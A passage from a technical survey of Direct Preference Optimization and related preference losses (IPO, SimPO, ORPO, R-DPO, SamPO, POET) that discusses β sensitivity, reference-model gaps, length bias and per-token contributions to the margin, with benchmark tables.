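| Before DPO | 0.500 | 0.435 | 7.57 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 14.03 | 0.773 | 0.462 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 13.29 | 0.778 | 0.483 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 16.06 | 0.766 | 0.536 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 16.25 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 7.86 |
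| 0.005 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 12.36 | 0.750 | 0.680 | degenerate |

Reward accuracy barely depends on β. In Mistral it rises from 0.718 at β = 0.1 to 0.766 at β = 0.005, while policy ranking accuracy rises from 0.495 to 0.704. Yet the smallest β gave a worse Mistral model than β = 0.01 and severely degraded Tülu, so a developer could not have used either accuracy to choose β. Liu and colleagues link the fragility at small β to extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens.

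These 2024 results come from two models of about 7 billion parameters, and a later test partly supports them. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied β for Mistral 7B and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench. Only β = 0.01 did relatively well, and some other settings left the model worse than before DPO.

The reference gap can also come from a different model. Using the stronger Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as the reference raised Mistral's best score from 16.25 to 20.25, with β at 1. The same reference lowered Tülu's score to 7.85, below its score before DPO, whereas using Llama 3 70B raised Tülu's best score from 10.46 to 11.17. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference must resemble the model being trained. Margins in such runs do not start at zero, because the two models' gaps differ. Llama 3 and Tülu 2 also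 split text into different tokens, so the margin in that run has no per-token terms. DPO still worked without the decomposition, and its loss uses only one reference log-probability per response.

### What other losses put in place of the margin

Several related methods change the quantity inside the loss. In the table, |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and "average" means the average log-probability per token under the policy.

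| Method | Quantity in the loss | One token's part |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β · (policy gap − reference gap) | β · log (π / ref) |
| IPO | policy gap − reference gap − 1/(2τ) | log (π / ref) |
| SimPO | β · (average for y⁺ − average for y⁻) − γ | (β / \|y\|) · log π |
| ORPO | log-odds of y⁺ − log-odds of y⁻ | no exact split |

IPO's loss is squared rather than logistic, so it is lowest when the policy gap exceeds the reference gap by exactly 1/(2τ), where τ is a constant that the developer sets. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5. The push on the tokens shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, reaches zero at the target and reverses beyond it, whereas DPO's push never reaches zero. A policy can meet the target and still rank the rejected response higher. If the reference gap is −15, for example, the policy gap at the target is −10.

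SimPO uses no reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define a response's reward as β times its average log-probability per token and subtract a target margin γ from the difference between the two rewards. They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the reward difference minus γ reaches zero when the preferred response's average is 0.5 higher, which makes its typical token 1.65 times as probable as the other response's. The logistic factor is still 0.5 at that point, the same as for a DPO pair at the start of training, so SimPO continues to push the averages apart. *The Alignment Paradox* instead describes the push as persisting until the averages differ by γ/β.

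Earlier methods had already used a fixed target and averaging. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes two from about the same time as DPO. SLiC-HF stops pushing a pair apart once the policy gap reaches a set value, and RRHF compares average log-probabilities.

Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because they regard it as close to the quantity that guides text generation. In UltraFeedback's training data, they found that average log-probability incorrectly ranked almost half the pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes SimPO as matching the reward ranking to the likelihood ranking at generation time. The two rankings are guaranteed to match only when the responses are equally long. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a dispreferred one has 100 tokens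 with an average of −0.6. SimPO gives the preferred response the higher reward, but the total log-probabilities are −100 and −60, so ordinary sampling is far more likely to produce the dispreferred one. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to sample from the length-normalised likelihood.

ORPO compares the log-odds of the two responses, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities (the exponential of its average log-probability). It also adds a supervised fine-tuning term, −log p for the preferred response. The log-odds are a nonlinear function of the average log-probability, so they are not a sum with one term per token. Their gradient is still a sum over tokens, but with an extra factor of 1/(1 − p). This factor is 2 when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9, so it scales up the gradient more for responses whose tokens are already probable.

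Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared them on UltraFeedback prompts. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
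| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO leads consistently here, but other groups have not always reproduced that lead. In the SLIME comparison, for example, it scored poorly on Arena-Hard. The choice of settings can determine which method scores higher. For Mistral, ORPO scored 14.7 in a setting that Liu, Liu and Cohan consider comparable to theirs. That score beats DPO at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01.

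Varying the target margin γ again shows that reward accuracy is a poor measure of quality. As γ rose, SimPO's reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept increasing, but its win rate rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) attributes such drops in probability to SimPO's objective, which widens the difference between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses without controlling either one.

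### The reference gap as a target for each pair

DPO's margin can be written as β · policy gap − β · reference gap, which has the same form as SimPO's. The term β · reference gap replaces γ and varies by pair. Liao and colleagues call this an instance-level implicit margin. Under this reading, the target is high for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly by a wide gap, and negative for pairs that it ranks wrongly. This explains why Chen and colleagues saw so few corrections, since the pairs that most need reranking have the lowest targets.

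Liao and colleagues argue that the target matters more than β, because β only changes how steep the logistic curve is. Steepness is all that β changes in DPO, where the target, measured in units of the policy gap, is the reference gap for any β. In SimPO the target is γ/β, so changing β also changes the target. The results of Liu, Liu and Cohan show that steepness has large effects of its own, since it determines how far a pair moves before its weight becomes small.

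Their method, RMiPO, uses the policy itself to compute a target for each pair. It measures how much each response's log-probability rises when the policy is given the prompt. The target is small if the preferred response's log-probability rises by much more than the other's, and takes its maximum value if it rises by the same amount or less. The largest targets therefore go to pairs that the policy seems to have the wrong way round, which is roughly the reverse of DPO. Liao and colleagues report better results than existing methods, with over 15% less training overhead.

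They also point out that the reference model helps correct for how common a response is in general. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt, so a loss based on the policy's probabilities alone mixes a response's relevance to the prompt with its general popularity. When the policy and the reference are similar models, this popularity appears in both gaps, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

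The reference gap is still an odd target because it reflects how probable the responses are rather than how much better one is than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the difference in their ratings to measure how much better one is. Its algorithms achieve a faster statistical rate than DPO when the ratings are accurate, and they tolerate some rating errors.

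*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) derives a similar family of losses by replacing the reference model with other priors in DPO's derivation. To recover SimPO, the prior has to include the policy's own probability raised to the power 1 − 1/|y|. This prior changes as the policy trains, but the derivation of the optimal policy assumes a fixed prior. So although the formulas match, SimPO does not inherit DPO's guarantee of an exact optimum.

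### When the log-ratio is the right form

A preference label could mean that the better response should be the more probable one, or it could show only the direction in which to change the reference model. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the labels show this direction and DPO's log-ratio is the correct reward.

They suppose that the chosen responses are samples from the reference model and the rejected ones are samples from a worse model. The aim is to reach some better target policy. The condition is that the step from the worse model to the reference matches the step from the reference to the target:

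ref(y) / worse(y) is proportional to ( target(y) / ref(y) )^β

They call the normalised ratio of target to reference the differential information distribution. They prove that, if the condition holds, β · log (π / ref), plus any constant, is the only reward with which preference training recovers the target.

For example, let β be 1 and suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model writes A with probability 0.2, and the target probability is 0.5. The target odds of A are four times the reference's, so the worse model's odds must be a quarter of the reference's, or 1 to 16. A is then the chosen response in 80% of the pairs that contain both. DPO multiplies the reference's odds of 1 to 4 by the labels' odds of 4 to 1, which gives the target odds of 1 to 1. A reward of log π without a reference would instead make the policy write A 80% of the time. Low policy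 ranking accuracy is therefore not always a training failure, since the correct policy here is no more likely to write A than B, even though A is chosen in most of these pairs.

Won and colleagues confirmed the theorem on artificial data built to satisfy the condition, where DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO and SimPO. Real data may not satisfy it. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores determine which response is preferred, and nothing ensures that the rejected responses come from a model one matching step behind the reference. As an indirect test, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and on another dataset, Magpie-Pro, with either β · log (π / ref) or β · log π as the reward. A separate reward model gave higher scores to the answers from the models trained with the log-ratio. This favours keeping the reference over simply deleting it, but it does not rule out SimPO,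 which also averages the log-probability over the response's tokens.

The theory offers another explanation for likelihood displacement. If the target spreads probability over more varied responses than the reference, it must take some from the reference's most likely responses, which often include the preferred ones. To test this, Won and colleagues built a variant of DPO that raises the preferred response's likelihood while preventing the dispreferred response's likelihood from rising. On instruction-following it did worse than standard DPO, scoring 24.0% on Arena-Hard after training on one dataset, against 25.4–30.0% for DPO. It did better on factual question answering. These results fit Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement does less harm where many different answers are acceptable.

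### How length enters the margin

Subtracting the reference gap also removes most of the effect of length on raw probabilities. Suppose a preferred response has 300 more tokens than its rival and those tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5. They contribute −150 to the policy gap and about −150 to the reference gap, so their net effect on the margin is small. With no reference model and β at 0.1, the same pair would start with a margin of −15. The loss would then produce a strong gradient towards making long text more probable. When Liu, Liu and Cohan trained Mistral with β · log π as the reward, its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for their best DPO model and 205 before training.

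DPO remains sensitive to length because any shift that training applies to all tokens adds up over the response. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, which raises its probability by about 1%, the preferred response's 300 extra tokens add 0.1 · 0.01 · 300 = 0.3 to the margin. The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about what made the answer better. If the preferred response is shorter by 300 tokens, the same shift lowers the margin by 0.3.

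Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum makes DPO overestimate the reward of long preferred responses and give them more weight in training. But a longer preferred response gains from the sum only if its tokens have become more probable on average, and DPO often makes both responses less probable. Overestimating the preferred response's reward also lowers the pair's weight, because the weight falls as the margin grows. Long responses can still dominate the update because they contribute more token gradients.

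Lu and colleagues show that the length difference matters in practice. They split UltraFeedback into 27,000 pairs with a longer preferred response and 27,000 with a shorter one, then trained Tülu 2 13B on each set. The model's average score over five benchmarks was 49.69 before this training. It rose to 50.99 with the longer preferred responses and fell to 40.59 with the shorter ones. Most of the fall came from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where the score dropped from 37 to 6.

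The length bias in preference data is usually small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports average lengths of 79.6 tokens for preferred and 75.7 for dispreferred responses in HH. Pythia 2.8B nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long after DPO, and longer still with a smaller β. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers written by the trained policies. Summing over tokens within training pairs therefore explains only part of the bias. Much of it appears when the learned reward is applied to text unlike the training data.

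### R-DPO and SamPO

R-DPO, the remedy of Park and colleagues, subtracts a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this cost replaces the margin in the loss with

m + α · ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| )

R-DPO adds margin when the preferred response is longer because length already explains part of the judge's preference, which leaves less for the policy to learn. At token level, it adds α to every term. Since α is a constant, it has no gradient and affects training only through the pair weight, just as the reference gap does. With α at 0.01, the starting weight is 0.38 instead of 0.5 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the other, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

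R-DPO kept the length of Pythia's answers close to that of the starting model. At the same β, it did not significantly change win rates as judged by GPT-4. R-DPO models with a small β wrote answers as long as those of plain DPO with β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on Reddit summaries. On HH, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, by which point its answers had almost doubled in length. R-DPO kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

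SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, sums the same number of per-token terms for both responses by randomly sampling as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains. For responses of 500 and 200 tokens, it keeps 200 terms from each, so a uniform shift cancels exactly. On the pairs with shorter preferred responses, SamPO raised Tülu's benchmark average from 40.59 to 49.73, which prevents the collapse but only returns the model to its starting level.

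Lu and colleagues also trained two models on all of UltraFeedback, keeping most settings the same across methods. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores and average answer lengths in tokens.

| Method | Tülu 2 13B: score | Length | Llama 3 8B Instruct: score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.99 | 262 | 22.92 | 421 |
| DPO | 15.02 | 372 | 23.20 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.40 | 250 | 27.44 | 377 |
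| SimPO | 7.84 | 336 | 31.29 | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.60 | 339 | 32.01 | 375 |

SamPO scored best on both models. In a larger test on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, human annotators accepted an average of 78% of SamPO's answers and 72% of DPO's. SamPO does not always shorten answers. On Reddit summaries, Pythia's outputs averaged 70 tokens with SamPO and 54 with DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another method, which changes how the likelihood is calculated to separate verbosity from the rest of the preference. It reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

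### What averaging gives up

Dividing by length is the simplest remedy, and SimPO depends on it. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the win rate of the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. DPO's correlation was 0.59, which is consistent with the reference model already correcting for part of the length effect.

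Averaging loses some useful properties of the sum. In DPO's sum, an opening shared by both responses cancels exactly. After averaging, a token in that opening counts for 1/200 in a 200-token preferred response and 1/500 in a 500-token dispreferred one, so training pushes its probability up, or down if the preferred response is the longer one. The model therefore learns from tokens that cannot have influenced the judge's choice. A decisive token, such as a wrong digit in a calculation, also counts for less the longer its response is.

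Averaging over tokens also removes the link to total reward, because the prompt's value no longer cancels. Suppose both responses have a total reward of 2 and the prompt's value is 1, so that each response's token terms sum to 1 at DPO's optimum. The average is then 0.005 for a 200-token response and 0.002 for a 500-token one, even though their total rewards are equal.

Lu and colleagues object that averaging erases the variation among tokens. They tested a version of DPO that averages the token terms and multiplies by the mean length of the two responses. It scored 14.53 on Tülu, against 17.60 for SamPO. On average, SamPO's random sums equal the mean token term times the shorter response's length, so the two methods differ in scale and in sampling noise, and either difference could explain the gap. SamPO can also stop the terms for a shared opening from cancelling exactly, because it may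 keep an opening token in one response and drop it from the other.

Averaging can also overcorrect. In tests by Lu and colleagues on HH, Pythia's answers after SimPO averaged 15 tokens. Where the dataset's preferred reply offered to send links, the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to those of the starting model 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, where omissions are easier to notice, the win rate was 33%.

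## Which tokens carry most of the margin?

In the Canberra example, one token supplies 94% of the margin. The evidence on real pairs is less direct, because none of the studies below adds up the token terms of both responses and reports how much of the margin comes from the largest ones. Some examine the token terms but pool them over many contexts. Others measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model at each position, or use a separate reward model to score part of a response. The studies mostly find that a few tokens change far more than the rest, often near the start of the response, but it is less clear how much of the margin those tokens supply.

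### A few very large terms

In experiments varying β on Mistral 7B, Liu and colleagues computed log (π / ref) for every token in UltraFeedback's validation responses and averaged it for each vocabulary entry. The log-probabilities of most entries barely changed, but those of a small portion changed a great deal, usually downwards. With a smaller β, more entries had large changes.

These log-ratios leave out the factor β. A log-ratio of −10 at β = 0.005 gives a token term of −0.05, the same as a log-ratio of −0.5 at β = 0.1. More extreme probabilities at a small β therefore don't show that fewer tokens supply the margin. Averaging by vocabulary entry also hides the effect of context, because the average for "not" is zero if it gains in one sentence what it loses in another.

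Among entries that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-text token fell most, and it fell further at small β. A model less likely to stop writes longer answers, which fits the observed lengths. But both responses in a pair normally end with this token, so only the difference between its two terms counts towards the margin.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tokens rather than vocabulary averages. The table shows the tokens' log-ratios after DPO on UltraFeedback, again without β.

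| | Mistral 7B Instruct | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens examined | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Average log-ratio | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Share of tokens below −2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average log-ratio of those tokens | −4.09 | −5.90 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −57.4 |

Multiplying the counts by the averages shows that the tokens below −2 account for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability in both models. Calculating their share of the margin would require separate sums for the two responses.

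The most common tokens in Mistral's extreme group are full stops, line breaks and "the". Common tokens seem to have extreme falls about as often as their frequency would predict, so DPO may not be singling them out. Function words, punctuation, white space and single letters make up 42% of the group. Saini and colleagues counted the 53 most frequent token types in Mistral's vocabulary and found that they make up 41% of the text in a similar dataset, though these types don't exactly match the categories above.

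Im and colleagues argue that this concentration explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less likely. They also tested a length-normalised version of DPO with a penalty for changing the pair's combined probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest log-ratios moved towards zero and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. In Mistral, the win rate also rose, from 23.7% to 25.5%, but the lowest log-ratio fell from −22.6 to −40.3. The lowest log-ratio is therefore evidently a poor guide to model quality.

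Not every pair has such outliers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows one in which DPO's per-token terms look nearly uniform.

### Divergence in early tokens

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained with iterative DPO with the fine-tuned model it started from. It gave both models 1,000 instructions and estimated the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position. The divergence was high for the first tokens and fell as the response went on. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in DPO versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) also found it when comparing safety-tuned models with their untuned versions.

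This divergence times β is the average token term over tokens sampled from the policy at that position, but the margin depends on the tokens in a fixed pair of responses. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with "Certainly". The divergence at the first position is then large, but if both responses in a pair open with that word, the word's two terms cancel in the margin.

Early tokens also have more room for large positive terms. No probability can exceed 1, so a token's term can't exceed β · log (1 / ref), where ref is the token's reference probability. Negative terms have no such limit. At β = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.23 for a token with a reference probability of 0.1, but only 0.0105 for one with a reference probability of 0.9. Shao and colleagues found that token probabilities rise along the response to as much as 0.9, as the text so far narrows down what can follow.

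*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation based on gradients. For example, once a model has begun a refusal, the rest is highly predictable, so supervised fine-tuning and DPO both produce only small gradients for the later tokens.

The advantage reading also predicts large early terms, even when the reward depends on the end of the response. In the two-token tree, for example, the first position supplies most of the margin between "aa" and "ba", although that position receives no reward. An early term can therefore be large even if the judge's preference was not based on the opening itself.

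Position is also hard to separate from wording, because openings contain characteristic words. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measures shifts by how highly the base model ranks the aligned model's preferred token. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that the shifts fall mainly on stylistic tokens, such as discourse markers, and get smaller later in the response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a control that would help separate position from wording. For each token type, it subtracts the average divergence at the positions where the type occurs, which leaves the part specific to the token.

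The early peak does not always appear. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and on safety prompts their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer.

### Training on shortened responses

Qi and colleagues tested whether reward models can learn from only the openings of responses. They cut both responses in each pair to the same percentage of their original length and trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on the shortened pairs. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response.

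| Training data | Full | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

DPO gave similar results. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on full Skywork responses raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.45% to 24.90%. Training on only the first half of each response gave 25.19%, and training on the first third gave 23.51%. Training on the first quarter gave 21.13%, no better than before training.

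Accuracy changed more in some categories than it did overall. With Skywork responses cut to half their length, accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise. Cutting both responses by the same percentage preserves their relative lengths, so a model could still use length as a cue.

People wrote the responses in SHP, so the researchers conclude that the effect is not a by-product of machine-generated text. But a response that opens carefully often ends carefully too, whoever wrote it. The experiments keep only the openings, so they don't show whether the second halves would have worked as well. If the second halves would have, the information is repeated throughout the response rather than concentrated at the start.

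Another of their tests uses the token terms directly. They calculated the implicit reward of each response up to a cutoff and checked whether the preferred response had the higher reward. Agreement with the labels was already high for short openings and improved as they included more text. This measures how often the partial margin has the right sign, but not how much of the full margin it contains. The running sum also includes an estimate of the reward from the rest of the response, so a correct early lead may reflect a prediction about later text.

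Switching models partway through an answer gives more direct evidence that early tokens steer later ones. Qi and colleagues used the DPO model to generate the first tokens and the reference model to generate the rest. A separate reward model scored these answers higher than answers generated throughout by a blend of the two models, for the same total divergence from the reference.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured the quality of openings without using token terms. They cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various positions, had two language models complete the openings, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions scored higher when the opening came from the preferred response, even after very early cuts. The difference grew with longer openings, but at a slowing rate. These scores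 measure how promising an opening is, which is close to the value of a state in the token-level theory.

Their training method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. To separate equal length from mere shortness, they trained a Mistral 7B base model on responses cut in different ways. These are the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates with DPO, in per cent:

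| Share of length kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of each response's own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| Of the shorter response's length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

Making the lengths equal added 8 to 12 points at every setting, while shortening the equal-length responses further changed the result by at most 2 points. SamPO, which samples tokens from throughout the longer response, reached 22.4% in the same setting. Most of POET's gain over DPO therefore seems to come from removing the length difference rather than concentrating on early tokens.

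Truncation also requires the original label to hold for the shortened pair. Xiao and colleagues tested this by completing the truncated response and comparing the result with the shorter response. The same response was preferred in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points on one Llama 3 dataset with 93.8% agreement, but raised it by 4.2 points in the Mistral setting, where agreement was only 91.4%. The researchers warn that POET may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the final answer can decide which response is better. It suits safety training better because a refusal usually shows in the first words. Mistral trained with DPO on safety preferences answered 45.2% of harmful requests safely, and adding POET raised this to 82.1%.

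### Masking frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues sort tokens by frequency instead of position. Under Qwen's vocabulary, 69 token types make up 55.1% of the response text in the HH dialogues and 85.9% of the tokens that occur in both responses of a pair. The researchers say these types dominate the response's score, but their evidence is a count of occurrences. A comma that appears 40 times in each response may add almost nothing to the margin if its terms are small or similar in both responses.

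Their stronger evidence is about how informative the tokens are. On responses to UltraFeedback prompts, they tested whether token types more common in preferred responses in one set of pairs were also more common in preferred responses in another. This signal was four to five times as strong for the less frequent types, relative to how much text each group covers.

They also reversed their reward-model test, deleting the frequent tokens instead of keeping only those. Agreement with human labels fell from 67.8% to 61.4%, compared with 56.7% when they deleted the same number of tokens at random. Both deletions make the text less coherent, which explains part of the fall, but the smaller drop for frequent tokens suggests that they carry less information than average. The test measures what a reward model can learn from the tokens, so it doesn't estimate the tokens' DPO terms.

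During training, Saini and colleagues set the terms to zero for the roughly 50 token types that each make up more than 0.2% of the response text. The masked tokens stay in the context used to predict later tokens. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Masked types | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43 |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.15 |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.06 |
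| About 100 most frequent | 42.70 |
| 50 at random | 50.18 |
| 50 of middling frequency | 49.72 |
| 50 of low frequency | 49.55 |

The 50-type mask also improved the Qwen2.5 7B model, from 49.72% to 52.78%, and raised both models' scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. However, masking either 25 or 100 types made the Llama model worse than plain DPO. If frequent tokens contributed only noise, masking 25 types should have brought part of the gain. The benefit appears only near one setting, so it is hard to attribute to frequency in general.

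The random mask is a weak control because it matches the number of types but not the amount of text. Fifty random types cover very little text, so masking them leaves training almost the same as ordinary DPO. Under Qwen's vocabulary, a random selection needed about 20,900 types on average to cover as much text as the frequent types. The researchers used selections of that size to analyse token counts, but not to train a model. Removing any large part of the sum could change the pair weights, so some of the improvement might not depend on which tokens they masked.

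Another possible mechanism is gradient entanglement. Leaving out the frequent tokens made the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses point in less similar directions at every checkpoint the researchers measured. Masking might also affect when a model learns to stop, because the published lists of frequent tokens for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 include an end-of-text token.

### Changes over time and noise

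The set of tokens with the largest terms changes during training. *Se-DPO* tracked 200 UltraFeedback examples across 15 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 2,000 examples. The groups of tokens with the largest terms early and late in training overlapped by 56%. Groups containing 20% of the tokens would overlap by about 20% if the two rankings were unrelated, so the early ranking only partly predicts the late one. The paper also reports a lower figure, 33.6%, for the token weights that its training method learned in a separate run.

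Some of this movement may be noise. *Se-DPO* calculated how much each token's term varied over the second half of the checkpoints and compared this with the reference model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The rank correlation was 0.86, so terms tended to vary more where the reference model was less certain.

The softmax makes such a relationship likely. Suppose training raises a token's logit by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. If the token's probability was 0.10, it rises to 0.155, and at β = 0.1 the term is 0.044. If the probability was 0.99, the same change gives a term of only 0.0004. A small change in the network can therefore produce a much larger term at an uncertain position than at a confident one.

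Entropy alone can't separate meaningful large terms from noisy ones, because a large term at an uncertain position may still reflect real learning. *Nudging* (2024) compared base models with their aligned versions and found that the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of the positions where alignment had changed the model's choice, but at only 11% of all positions. A preference has the most room to change the answer at these uncertain positions, but terms are also easiest to disturb there. The variance in *Se-DPO* likewise includes steady learning between checkpoints, and its link with entropy was weaker among tokens with large terms.

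A response's implicit reward can be informative even when the ranking of its individual tokens is not, because noise that is independent across tokens partly cancels in the sum. *Se-DPO* found almost no correlation (below 0.05) between the noise in neighbouring terms. Suppose each of 200 tokens has a true term of 0.01 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each term is then mostly noise, but their sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

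## Do the token terms locate what made a response better or worse?

A large token term shows that training changed the token's probability, but not that the token made the response better or worse. To test whether it did, researchers need to know where the error is before they look at the terms. Otherwise, they can find a reason why almost any token with a large term mattered. They also need a copy of the text without the error, since a term can be large just because the model was uncertain at that point. Finally, they need many cases, because a few well-chosen examples could support either answer.

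Existing data for mathematics could be used to test whether token terms locate errors. *Process reward models* score a solution step by step, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that developers usually train them on solutions labelled with the position of the first wrong step. Later steps are not labelled because it is often unclear what would count as a correct step after a wrong one. Researchers could check whether the step whose token terms have the lowest total is the one marked as wrong. Most of the published evidence is less direct, consisting of a few illustrated examples and tests of whether total scores rank complete answers correctly.

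### A false salary

The best-known demonstration comes from Rafailov and colleagues' token-by-token derivation of DPO. It uses a Reddit post by someone who named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview, was offered $38,000, and asks whether to negotiate. A correct summary gives the offer as "38 k" for an entry-level position. The researchers wrote a second version that changed the offer to "250 k" and the job to a management position. They shaded each token in both versions by its term, computed from Pythia 2.8B after DPO and its fine-tuned reference model.

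The terms of the altered words stood out, while those of the other tokens stayed much the same. Results were similar for a summary that falsely mentioned a "busted knee" in a post about a runner with shin splints, and for one that falsely mentioned an "iPhone" in a post about choosing a video camera. In all three cases the model also gave the correct summary the higher total reward.

This design meets the first two requirements because the researchers placed the errors themselves and kept the original summary for comparison. The second error in the salary example is especially informative because the text before it already contained a false salary. The model's terms for the words in between were ordinary, and the management position still stood out. However, the test covers only three summaries, with four altered passages in total. Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative and say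 it needs a larger study.

The examples also lack a harmless edit for comparison. "250 k" is false, but it is also surprising after this post, and improbable tokens have more room for their log-probability to change. Replacing "38 k" with an unusual but accurate phrase, such as "thirty-eight grand", would help separate the two effects. If that phrase also stood out, the terms would reflect unusual wording rather than falsehood.

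A larger study would have to decide which token counts as the error. If the terms behave like advantages, the negative term should fall on the token that first lowers the response's expected reward. Once the summary contains "250", "k" is the natural continuation, so the term for "k" could be near zero even though "k" is part of the false figure.

### Missed tokens and a rewarded error

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a related pattern in the policy's probabilities during DPO training. The first token of a wrong passage usually had a low probability, and the tokens after it had much higher ones. This suggests that a test should look for a signal at the start of an error rather than throughout the passage.

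Their one example of token terms is less favourable to DPO than the salary example. The prompt is to arrange 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and name the first number. DPO gave nearly uniform terms to the tokens of both responses. It gave lower terms to a few wrong tokens in the dispreferred response, including "13", but other differences that the researchers considered decisive did not stand out. Their own method, DPO-BMC, gave higher terms to phrases such as "descending order" and lower ones to the wrong tokens.

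This is a single pair of separately written responses, so there is no unaltered copy for comparison. The choice of decisive tokens is also debatable, because "descending order" repeats the prompt and a response could include the phrase and still name the wrong number.

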